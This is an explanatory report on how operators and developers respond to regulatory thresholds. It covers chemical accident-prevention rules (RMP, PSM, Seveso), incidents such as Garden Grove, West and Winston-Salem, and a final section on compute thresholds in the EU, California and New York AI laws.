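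A 13 percent rise in emissions can offset much of the cut at a regulated plant because it applies to all of the company's other plants. If the regulated plant cuts its emissions by 100 tons and the company's unregulated plants together emit 440 tons, a 13 percent rise at those plants adds back about 57 tons.

Gibson also found that regulated plants increased their emissions to water by 105 percent. Some pollution controls wash contaminants out of the exhaust into water, so a plant can meet an air limit by polluting a river. This is the closest parallel in the air data to replacing one chemical hazard with another. Earlier studies of steel, chemical and metal plants found little or no shift to water pollution in response to air rules, so the result is less certain than the large percentage makes it seem.

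Leakage of chemical stocks to unregulated sites would probably differ from leakage of production under air rules. Air rules were stricter in some counties than in others, so companies had a reason to move production between counties. RMP applies throughout the country, so an owner gains nothing by moving 12,000 pounds of ammonia to another county without also dividing it or passing it to someone else. A farm supply chain with dozens of depots could do this much more easily than the owner of a single cold store. In the industries that Curtis and colleagues studied, companies with more than one plant produced about 80 percent of output. But storing ammonia elsewhere is much cheaper than relocating a factory, so a company could do it sooner and for a smaller saving.

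### Accidents at large and small sites

If chemicals do move to smaller sites, the effect depends partly on whether those sites have more accidents. In a 2000 paper, James Belke, an EPA analyst, examined the first accident histories that sites filed under RMP. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues followed with *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* in 2003. Most sites reported no accidents in the previous five years. Sites with more employees and greater chemical hazards were more likely to report one.

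A large site can have more accidents than a small one simply because it has more pipes, more tanks and more work going on. To judge whether moving chemicals to small sites reduces the hazard, the useful measure is accidents per pound of chemical, or per delivery or repair. Suppose a large site has a 3 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and ten small sites that together hold the same amount each have a 1 percent chance. Moving the whole stock from the large site to the small ones raises the expected number of accidents from 0.03 to 0.10 a year, even though each small site has a lower risk. The accidents would generally be smaller, so the total harm could rise or fall.

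Operators below the thresholds do not file accident histories, so researchers cannot use these records to tell whether a site storing 9,900 pounds of ammonia has more accidents than one storing 10,100. Small sites inside the program are a poor substitute for unregulated ones because they have to meet RMP's safety requirements.

Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), found higher death rates at small workplaces than at large ones. The deaths include falls and vehicle accidents, so the finding is weak evidence about chemical releases, but it is consistent with the concern behind OSHA's advice to small businesses. A refinery can assign an engineer to inspect relief valves, while the person who looks after the ammonia at a small cold store may also repair the doors and forklifts.

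However, a small site can be better equipped to manage chemical hazards than a large one. A small warehouse owned by a chemical company can call on the parent company's specialists, while an independent factory with several hundred workers may have nobody who understands runaway reactions. Moving a chemical is most likely to increase the risk when the new holder knows less about it, whatever the size of the site.

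### Reactive chemicals outside the rules

An unlisted hazard may replace a listed one, and unlisted chemicals already cause many serious accidents. The CSB's 2002 study *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* examined 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 that involved uncontrolled chemical reactions. Forty-eight of these incidents killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither PSM nor RMP covered.

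This share shows that an operator can leave both programs and still have a chemical capable of killing people. It does not show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous pound for pound, because there are far more of them and the CSB had no count of how many sites used each kind. It also does not show that companies had switched to unlisted chemicals to avoid regulation, since many of the incidents happened before either rule existed.

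*SB 883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials' analysis of a California bill, quotes the CSB on the conditions that can make a chemical react dangerously. Besides heat and mixing, these include pressure, concentration and impurities that speed up the reaction, none of which a list of substances captures well.

Runaway polymerization accounted for nearly 15 percent of US incidents involving uncontrolled reactions between 1980 and 2001, according to CSB data cited in Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Faces Scrutiny After GKN Thermal Runaway Incident*. In these accidents, small molecules link into long chains and give off heat, which speeds up the reaction and so produces more heat.

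The CSB recommended that EPA extend RMP to reactive hazards that could seriously harm the public, including those from self-reactive chemicals and from dangerous combinations of chemicals. It also asked EPA to record reactive incidents as a separate category in its accident data. By May 2026 EPA had still not added reactive chemicals to its list, as CalMatters (2026) reported after an emergency involving one of them.

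### The Garden Grove tank

On May 21, 2026, a tank of methyl methacrylate began to overheat at a GKN Aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California. Manufacturers use this flammable liquid to make acrylic plastics, and GKN makes aircraft windows and canopies. CalMatters reported that a valve in the tank's cooling system had failed. In its letter *Demand for Restitution of Emergency Response Costs* (2026), the County of Orange also blamed a cooling system failure.

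Firefighters sprayed the outside of the tank with water. They could not inject a chemical to stop the reaction, partly because the reacting liquid had gummed up the valves. The tank eventually cracked, which relieved the pressure without an explosion. Officials lifted the last evacuation orders on May 26.

The Assembly committee's analysis puts the tank's contents at 5,000 to 7,000 gallons. NOAA, the federal agency that gives scientific advice on spills, lists about 6,500 gallons on its incident page, *Release of Methyl Methacrylate; Garden Grove, California* (2026). At roughly 7.9 pounds a gallon, that is about 51,000 pounds. The site held more than that, and in July the California Department of Toxic Substances Control's *Emergency Permit for Management of Hazardous Waste* (2026) allowed GKN to stabilize about 18,000 gallons in two tanks.

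The Orange County District Attorney's Office (2026) said that more than 50,000 people from an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 households had to leave their homes. It ended its criminal investigation in August and announced a claims program of up to $100 million for residents and businesses. By October the company was due to pay out $125 million, according to *Company Behind Garden Grove Chemical Tank Emergency To Payout $125 Million* (Leon and King, 2026).

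The GKN plant, which has been in Garden Grove for 60 years, employs more than 500 people, so it is not a small site. GKN was also not avoiding an RMP threshold, because methyl methacrylate was not on EPA's list and had no threshold. The company could have held ten times as much without entering the program. California's accident prevention program did not list the chemical either.

Several other rules did apply. GKN had filed a hazardous materials business plan, which tells local officials what chemicals a site holds but is much less demanding than a risk management plan. The plant was also subject to the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, according to the Environmental Justice Health Alliance, an advocacy group. The act's text on GovInfo also lists methyl methacrylate as a hazardous air pollutant, but that list covers routine emissions, so a chemical can be on it without being subject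 to RMP.

Whether PSM applied is less clear. California enforces its own version, with the same 10,000-pound threshold for flammable liquids. Methyl methacrylate's flashpoint of about 50°F is low enough to qualify it as one, and the tank held about five times the threshold. OPB's *West Coast chemical emergencies raise questions* (2026) described the plant as one that would fall under this kind of regulation, but the state's workplace safety agency did not answer CalMatters's question about it by the publication's deadline.

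The uncertainty comes from the exemption for atmospheric storage tanks, which the California Department of Industrial Relations also limits to liquids that stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. Methyl methacrylate boils at about 213°F, so it stays below its boiling point in ordinary weather without cooling. GKN's tank had a cooling system, however, and Chemical Processing described the tank as pressurized. If that description is correct, the exemption would not apply. The reasoning behind the exemption suits many solvents, but it does not account for liquids that can heat themselves by reacting.

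A different threshold had affected how often inspectors visited. For much of the previous decade, the regional air quality agency classed GKN as a minor source of air pollution, so the agency did not have to inspect the plant often. After GKN reported problems in 2020, the agency found violations going back to 2017, including missing emissions records and equipment without permits. GKN paid more than $900,000 in a settlement without admitting liability, and the agency now inspects the plant every year. The violations did not involve the tank that overheated, so more frequent air inspections might not have prevented the emergency.

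California responded with SB 883, which the governor signed on September 27, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 883* (2026), adds methyl methacrylate to the list of chemicals in the state's accident prevention program and requires inspections of reactive chemical storage sites at least once every three years. A new storage site that could explode and hurt people beyond its boundary must have backup cooling or another approved safeguard, and it cannot be next to a home. The Assembly committee had suggested considering whether to add reactive hazards as a class, as the CSB recommended, but the law adds only this chemical to the list.

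The law leaves the threshold quantity to the state's environmental agency. Existing users vary greatly in size. A Rohm & Haas site in Hayward stores somewhat less than a million pounds, a company representative told The Almanac. The threshold would have to be below about 51,000 pounds to cover the Garden Grove tank on its own. A plant with a similar tank could then stay out of the program by ordering smaller loads, unless the agency sets the threshold low enough to make that impractical.

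## Rules written to limit threshold avoidance

In April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, detonated a stock of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. Neither PSM nor RMP listed ammonium nitrate, so no stock of it, however large, would have brought the plant under either rule. That August, President Barack Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, and OSHA and EPA spent the next decade trying to close this and other gaps in their rules. Most of these efforts stalled, failed in court or ended under the next administration before anyone had to comply. European regulators and EPA's own air pollution program have tried other ways to make thresholds harder to avoid or to reduce the benefit of avoiding them.

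### Adding chemicals and lowering thresholds

Regulators can add a chemical to a list or lower the threshold quantity for one already listed. Either change still leaves a cutoff, and some operators just above it will probably reduce their stocks to get below it.

Blast radius grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so halving the threshold for explosives shortens the radius of the largest unregulated explosion by only 21 percent. To halve that radius, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to one eighth of its current level, which would bring many more small businesses under the rules.

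A threshold is hardest to avoid when it is smaller than a normal delivery. For example, a water plant that buys chlorine in one-ton containers exceeds the PSM threshold with a single full container.

The same reasoning applies to fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate (FGAN), which still has no threshold under either rule. A rail car carries roughly 100 tons, so a 20-ton threshold would cover any plant that receives FGAN by rail. In January 2016 the CSB recommended that EPA add FGAN to the RMP list but left EPA to choose the threshold. It also asked EPA to write guidance for operators on calculating how far the blast from an FGAN explosion would reach.

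In 2014 and again in 2022, EPA asked for comments on listing ammonium nitrate. In February 2023 it told the CSB that it would evaluate the idea in a future action, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). In March the board classed its recommendation as open with an acceptable response, meaning that EPA had not done what the board asked but the board was satisfied with its direction. The 14 subjects covered by EPA's February 2026 proposal do not include adding chemicals to the list.

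The Winston Weaver Company's fertilizer plant in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, was outside the program when it caught fire on January 31, 2022, with about 600 tons of FGAN in the building and a nearby rail car. That was at least ten times as much as West had. Firefighters withdrew within about two hours, and the city asked some 6,500 people living within a mile to leave. The ammonium nitrate did not detonate, and nobody died.

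Listing ammonium nitrate might not have prevented that fire, but it would have required the company to study how a fire could start and spread, estimate the reach of an explosion, and coordinate with the fire department beforehand. The main objections are the cost to farm suppliers and the risk of a bad substitution. A dealer who gave up ammonium nitrate might sell urea, which is much less likely to explode, but might also sell more anhydrous ammonia.

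### Narrowing the retail exemption

A regulator can also cover more sites by reading an exemption more narrowly, without changing any list, as OSHA tried to do after West. For years it had treated a business as retail, and so exempt from PSM, if more than half its income came from direct sales to end users. Farmers who buy ammonia for their fields are end users, so a dealer with large ammonia tanks could be exempt. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported OSHA's complaint that the test exempted companies selling in bulk to other businesses.

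In a July 2015 memo, OSHA withdrew the 50 percent test and said it would exempt only businesses that the government's industry classification puts in retail trade, which are "organized to sell merchandise in small quantities to the general public." According to Arent Fox's *OSHA Warning*, the change would have extended PSM to about 4,800 more sites at a cost of more than $100 million, or at least $21,000 a site. The change was a response to the explosion at West, but PSM would have applied to these sites' ammonia and not to their ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded at West.

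Farm trade groups and several businesses sued because OSHA had not gone through a rulemaking with public comment. Judge Srinivasan (2016), in *Agricultural Retailers Ass'n v. United States Department of Labor*, decided the case on procedure, not on how dangerous the dealers' tanks were. Justia's *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016) summarizes the court's test, under which an OSHA action is a "standard" if it corrects a particular hazard rather than adjusting how the agency detects violations or enforces its rules. The new definition was a standard, so OSHA should have put it through a rulemaking. The three judges unanimously vacated OSHA's action, as Bloomberg Law's *Fertilizer Exemption Guidance Vacated in Win for Agriculture* (2016) reported.

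The ruling still allowed OSHA to make the same change through the slower process. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *28(j) Letter* (2016), OSHA had already begun consulting small businesses in May 2016 as the first step in a wider update of PSM. But PSM still exempts "retail facilities" without defining them.

After the ruling, *Process Safety Management Retail Exemption Enforcement Policy* (Galassi, April 2018) gave OSHA's regional offices a list of three groups that OSHA will not cite under PSM: wholesalers of farm supplies, of grain and field beans, and of other raw farm products. OSHA Law Blog's *PSM Retail Exemption in Farm Bill May Fall Victim to Politics* (2018) reproduces the list, which contains no income test. A farm supply wholesaler that sells mostly to other dealers would have failed the old 50 percent test, but OSHA will not cite it now. OSHA had tried to narrow the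 exemption, but in practice the policy broadened it for these industries.

These wholesalers must still follow OSHA's older standards on storing ammonium nitrate and handling ammonia, as the North Carolina Department of Labor noted when it adopted the policy. The department still listed the memo among its PSM guidance in *CPL 02-01-065* (June 2024).

The meaning of "retail" remains uncertain for other businesses. National Law Review describes a later case in which OSHA argued that a nationwide employer could claim the exemption only if it proved that a large release was unlikely. The employer hired a PSM consultant and satisfied OSHA, which withdrew the citations, saving the employer millions of dollars. The case did not settle whether OSHA can abandon the 50 percent test without a rulemaking.

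EPA has a retail exclusion too, but it covers only flammable fuels, so a farm supplier with a large ammonia tank cannot use it. A fuel dealer qualifies if more than half its income comes from direct sales to end users, or if it sells more than half its fuel through a cylinder exchange. The 2024 amendments let the dealer measure these shares over the last calendar year or the last fiscal year. In 2026 EPA proposed adding the previous 12 months as a third option. It also proposed requiring the dealer to keep the same choice for at least three years, to prevent "gamesmanship."

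Suppose a propane dealer gets 52 percent of its income from direct sales over the calendar year and 47 percent over its fiscal year. The dealer is exempt by the calendar year but not by the fiscal year. If the figures were reversed a year later, a dealer who could switch methods would be exempt again. The three-year commitment would prevent switching, but a dealer whose share of income from direct sales is close to 50 percent could still enter and leave the program from year to year under a single method.

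### Enforcing the general duty clauses

The two general duty clauses already apply below every threshold, so regulators could use them without writing a new rule. The Clean Air Act clause requires a site's owner to identify the hazards of a release by suitable methods, design and maintain a safe site, and limit the harm if a release happens. These duties are close to a short version of RMP. But to enforce the clauses, an agency has to find the site and then prove what the owner should have done.

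Under OSHA's general duty clause, the agency must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious injury, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Under PSM, an inspector only has to show that the process was covered and that, for example, the employer had no hazard analysis.

An employer that violates the general duty clause may face only a small penalty. In July 1992, a urea reactor exploded at Arcadian Corporation's fertilizer plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana. OSHA cited the company for 87 willful violations of the clause, one for each worker exposed to the danger, and proposed a penalty of $50,000 per violation, or $4.35 million in total. In *Reich v. Arcadian* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could cite a hazardous condition only once under the clause, however many workers it endangered. The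 maximum penalty for one willful violation was then $70,000.

Arcadian was a large manufacturer and the case had nothing to do with trimming a stock, but the ruling also limits what OSHA can threaten a small site with. In 2025 the maximum for a willful violation was about $165,000. If a site has a 1 percent chance each year of an inspection that ends in that penalty, the expected cost is

0.01 × $165,000 = $1,650 a year

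An owner who cared only about penalties would not spend much on safety to avoid that penalty. The Clean Air Act is a stronger deterrent because its maximum penalty is more than $120,000 for each day of violation, but EPA still has to learn that the site exists and inspect it.

EPA now also favors case-by-case enforcement for sites covered by RMP. In its 2026 proposal, it argues for concentrating on sites with poor safety records and, where needed, asking a court to order particular improvements. The 2024 amendments were based on the opposite view, that sites should make changes before an enforcement case forces them to. EPA's approach depends on accident reports, which sites below a threshold do not file, so it is weakest at those sites, where the clause matters most.

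Regulators can choose sites to inspect by industry, which lets them reach a small depot that has never filed anything with EPA. OSHA has run a regional inspection program for commercial sites that handle fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate (FGAN) and farm ammonia. When Kansas farm suppliers asked why, OSHA gave the explosion in West, Texas, as the reason. Inspectors can check these sites against the older storage standards, but under the 2018 policy they cannot cite a farm supply wholesaler under the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard.

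### Two tiers of duties in Europe

An operator has less reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it adds fewer duties. The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 splits the duties between two thresholds. An operator that reaches the lower one has to notify the authorities and write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An operator that reaches the upper one also has to produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan. Authorities normally inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

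The earlier made-up example of an air pollution permit shows what a smaller step can do. There, a compliance cost of $57,600 a year led plants up to 24 tons over the limit to shrink. The width of that gap depends on the square root of the cost:

gap = √(cost of complying / $100)

If the first tier cost only $14,400, a quarter as much, the range of sizes at which plants shrink to avoid it would halve to 12 tons. Some plants would also stop just below the upper tier, but they would already be doing the work the lower tier requires.

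Seveso is also harder to avoid by dividing a stock. PSM and RMP count each process separately, but Seveso counts everything an operator has at one establishment, apart from very small amounts kept where they could not start a major accident. It also adds different chemicals together when they pose the same general kind of danger. If q is the quantity of each chemical and Q is its threshold, the site is covered when

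q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

A site with 8 metric tons of chlorine and 15 of ammonia is below the individual thresholds of 10 and 50 tons. Seveso still applies because the fractions of each threshold add up to more than 1 (8/10 + 15/50 = 1.1), and building a wall between the two tanks would not change that.

The weakness of Seveso, from an American point of view, is how high the lower tier starts.

| Chemical | RMP: above | Seveso lower tier | Seveso upper tier |
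|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 2,500 lb | 22,000 lb | 55,000 lb |
| Ammonia, anhydrous | 10,000 lb | 110,000 lb | 441,000 lb |
| FGAN that passes a detonation test | Not listed | 2.8 million lb | 11 million lb |

The cold store with 12,000 pounds of ammonia would be far below the lower tier. The plants at West and Winston-Salem would also have been below it if their fertilizer had passed the test, although both would have been closer to coverage than they were under RMP. European countries can set stricter rules of their own. France, for instance, requires permits or registration for many smaller sites.

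Nobody appears to have measured whether sites bunch just below Seveso's lower-tier thresholds. The EU's accident database would not reveal much about these sites either, because countries have to report major accidents only at sites the directive covers.

A site outside the Seveso directive can add a great deal to an accident. In September 2019, fire spread across an upper-tier Lubrizol plant in Rouen, France, and a neighboring warehouse that was not a Seveso site but held some of Lubrizol's products. About 9,500 metric tons of material burned, more than 4,000 of them in the warehouse. Lubrizol could not have been storing goods next door to escape Seveso, since its own plant remained in the upper tier. But the directive counts what each operator holds, so a company can move part of its stock to a neighbor whose site has fewer duties.

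### Keeping a site in the program after it shrinks

RMP's prevention duties end as soon as a site's last covered process drops below its threshold. Regulators could instead keep the duties in place after that. EPA took this approach to toxic air pollutants for many years under its "once in, always in" policy.

A plant is a major source of hazardous air pollutants if it can emit 10 tons a year of one of them or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources have to meet strict standards based on the cleanest plants in their industry. Under a 1995 EPA memo, a plant that was a major source on the first compliance date for such a standard would remain subject to it permanently, even if its emissions later fell below the threshold.

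The policy was meant to keep plants from raising their emissions again after cutting them to meet a standard. Suppose a plant would emit 100 tons of a pollutant without controls, and the standard requires it to remove 99 percent. It then emits 1 ton, far below the 10-ton threshold. If the plant could then leave the category by accepting a limit of 9.9 tons, it could run its controls less and let its emissions rise almost tenfold.

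Critics objected that the policy removed a reason to cut emissions. A plant emitting 12 tons might have cut that to 8 by switching to a cleaner solvent, but it would still have had to meet the same standard and do the same paperwork. EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018 and made the change a formal rule in 2020. Its lawyers also argued that the Clean Air Act defines a major source by what it can emit now, not by what it once emitted.

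In 2024 EPA restored part of the policy for sources of seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including mercury. Congress overturned the 2024 rule in June 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars EPA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. The 2020 rule is therefore back in effect in 2026, and a major source can leave the category at any time by accepting a low enough emissions limit.

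If chemical rules covered a site permanently once it crossed the threshold, a cold store could not escape them by cutting its ammonia from 12,000 pounds to 9,900. But an owner who made the site safer by redesigning the system to run on 3,000 pounds would get no relief either. A lower threshold for leaving than for entering would treat the two differently. If RMP applied above 10,000 pounds and an operator could leave only below 5,000, the store at 9,900 would remain covered and the store at 3,000 would not.

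This arrangement would be unfair to older sites, because a cold store that cut its inventory to 9,900 pounds would have to stay in the program, while an identical new one would never enter it. A time limit would reduce the unfairness. For example, the operator might have to keep testing equipment and reporting accidents for only five years after dropping just below the threshold. EPA would then have accident records from before and after the reduction, which it now lacks.

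### Requiring a study of safer alternatives

A safer technology and alternatives analysis requires the operator to consider how to reduce the hazard and write down the answer, whereas all the remedies above depend on a quantity, an exemption or an inspector. The operator first considers inherently safer designs, such as a smaller stock or a less dangerous chemical. The operator then considers passive protections such as dikes and blast walls, active ones such as alarms, and finally procedures, such as a rule against filling a tank to capacity.

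Among the methods operators use to get below a threshold, replacing chlorine gas with bleach is at the top of this ranking. Keeping only 5,000 pounds of ammonia in a 20,000-pound tank reduces the stock, but it relies on a procedure, the weakest kind of protection. Under the current thresholds, both methods exempt a site from RMP entirely.

EPA first required an analysis of safer designs in January 2017, for paper, petroleum and chemical industry processes in Program 3, the strictest level of RMP. The rule also required operators to assess whether any safer design they found was practical. The main new provisions had compliance dates in 2021 and 2022 (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, 2026, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*), but EPA rescinded the analysis requirement in December 2019, before any site had to comply.

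EPA brought the analysis back in 2024 for petroleum and chemical manufacturers. Some also had to assess whether safer designs were practical and adopt at least one passive measure, or a combination of other measures that protected people equally well. This stricter duty applied to refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make gasoline components, plants within a mile of another petroleum or chemical plant in the program, and plants with a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. In February 2026 EPA proposed dropping all these requirements for existing processes.

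The accident record gives some support to each position. EPA counted 335 accidents with effects beyond the site between 2014 and 2023, of which 91, or 27 percent, happened at the 662 sites subject to the stricter duty. It emphasized that most accidents happened elsewhere. But these sites were fewer than 6 percent of the 11,510 in the program:

91 / 662 = 0.137 accidents per site

244 / 10,848 = 0.022 accidents per site

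The plants EPA chose had about six times as many accidents per site as the rest. Part of the difference exists because a recent accident was one of the ways a plant could qualify. The figures are still no evidence that EPA chose the wrong plants.

The argument about cost is stronger. EPA estimated that the safer measures would cost $168.7 million a year. Accidents at the same sites had cost an average of $277.6 million a year, so the measures would have to prevent about 60 percent of that damage to cover their cost, or 75 percent if the cost of the studies is included. EPA knew of no data suggesting so large an effect. The accident figure leaves out some harms that EPA did not put a price on, so the true break-even share is lower by an unknown amount.

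EPA also argues that prevention is already working. Covered sites had 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The number of covered sites also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate per site fell by 41 percent. Some sites that left the program may have had later accidents that were not counted. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the proposal, emphasizes the harm that remains. Its *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports more than 2,800 incidents at RMP sites since 2004, with 113 deaths.

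There is little direct evidence on whether these analyses prevent accidents. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California have long had similar requirements. In 2019 EPA compared accident rates and found that places with such rules did no better than the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, for a meaningful comparison. A national requirement might have produced better data. EPA has adopted one twice, but no site has yet had to comply with either version.

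EPA's other main objection is that a change can introduce a new hazard. A substitute chemical may be dangerous in a way the operator did not foresee, and a redesigned process may be unfamiliar to the people who run it. This is a reasonable argument against forcing a plant to adopt a particular technology but a poor one against requiring a study, because operators who leave RMP by substituting another chemical run the same risk and do not have to study it first.

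EPA would replace the 2024 duties with a requirement to analyze only new Program 3 processes, in any industry, and would ask operators to report which safer designs they considered and why they rejected any. There is a good case for starting with new plants. In a 2012 study of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, the National Research Council concluded that the best time to adopt an inherently safer design is early in the design of a process. Changing an existing plant can be expensive. EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a refinery's hydrofluoric acid unit.

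The proposal would still not cover a new cold store designed to hold 9,500 pounds of ammonia, so its owner would never have to consider whether 3,000 pounds would be enough. It would also not cover an existing site that reduces its stock and deregisters, except through the optional questions on the deregistration form.

To close this gap, EPA could require a short analysis as a condition of leaving the program. The operator would record the old and new quantities, where the removed chemical went, what replaced it and whether a larger reduction was practical. A water plant that had switched to bleach could do this in a page. The cold store at 9,900 pounds would have to explain why it had not reduced its stock further. EPA would probably have to require the analysis while the site was still in the program, before its stock fell below the threshold.

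The fate of the 2024 requirements is unsettled. EPA took comments on its proposal until May 11, 2026, according to its *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, and received about 31,000. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule late in the year, but Earthjustice still described the plan as a proposal in late September. A lawsuit is likely whatever EPA decides, since each earlier rewrite led to litigation, most of it still pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). Unless EPA finishes its changes first, petroleum and chemical plants will have until May 10, 2027, to comply with the 2024 requirement to study safer alternatives.

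## Compute thresholds and AI models built just under them

Recent AI laws set compute thresholds, which work much like threshold quantities. A developer takes on legal duties when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds the threshold. A developer who stops slightly short of the threshold has fewer duties, as does the owner of a cold store with 9,900 pounds of ammonia. Keeping less ammonia at least makes the worst possible accident smaller. Training compute is more loosely linked to a model's danger, and that link changes from year to year.

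### Why lawmakers count operations

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts during training so that the model makes fewer errors. A language model learns from text divided into short pieces called tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximation for ordinary language models:

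training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in a little over nine months.

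Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the errors it makes. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes some practical advantages of using compute as a threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the companies that supply the computing can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares most small firms.

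Testing what a model can do would address lawmakers' concerns more directly than measuring its training compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists. OSHA similarly preferred a threshold based on weight to a test based on "credible" releases. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

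### The cutoffs in Europe, California and New York

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The act classes such a model as having systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

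These duties began in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP may still have duties. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of those models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Like Seveso, the EU's AI rules therefore have two tiers, with compute thresholds a factor of 100 apart.

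California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework and report their risk assessments.

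The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
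| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million, for the fuller duties | Same as California |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |

The revenue test is the kind of small-business exemption that OSHA refused to put in PSM. A California Assembly committee analysis explains that legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections to the bill. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework. But a large company cannot get under the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

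### What goes into the total

Because the chemical rules count by process, OSHA had to decide which tanks belong to the same one. AI regulators similarly have to decide which training runs to count together. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it general abilities. Everything the same provider does to the model afterward counts as part of that model, so releasing an improved version under a new name does not restart the count. This is much like OSHA's rule that a pipe between two tanks makes them one process.

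A developer cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model, whereas a cold store can leave RMP by removing ammonia. In the EU, a provider above the threshold can still argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides.

Developers usually train a model further after pre-training. They may fine-tune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. California and New York count the operations used for both. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model.

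Heim and Koessler opposed counting this later training. In 2024 it usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Companies other than the original developer often did it. They also reported that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a model can become much more capable while the count barely rises. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, which strengthens the case for counting it, but the count can still understate gains in capability.

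When a different company modifies a model, the Commission applies a separate compute test to the modification. California and New York include later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Neither state's definition specifies how a company that downloads someone else's model should count the original training compute, which it may not know.

Deciding which compute to count is hardest for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even outputs the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

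In an invented example, a 400-billion-parameter teacher model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with the teacher takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer mixes these tokens with other text and trains a 70-billion-parameter student model on 10 trillion tokens.

| What the developer counts | Student's total |
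|---|---|
| Student's training and the trillion generated tokens | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| The same, but the developer generated 10 trillion tokens and kept one | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| The first total plus the teacher's own training | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Under the Commission's approach, the student model in the first row is at half the EU threshold, and the one in the second row is over it because of the rule on discarded outputs. The student in the third row would be well over the threshold by the method used there, but the Commission does not require that method.

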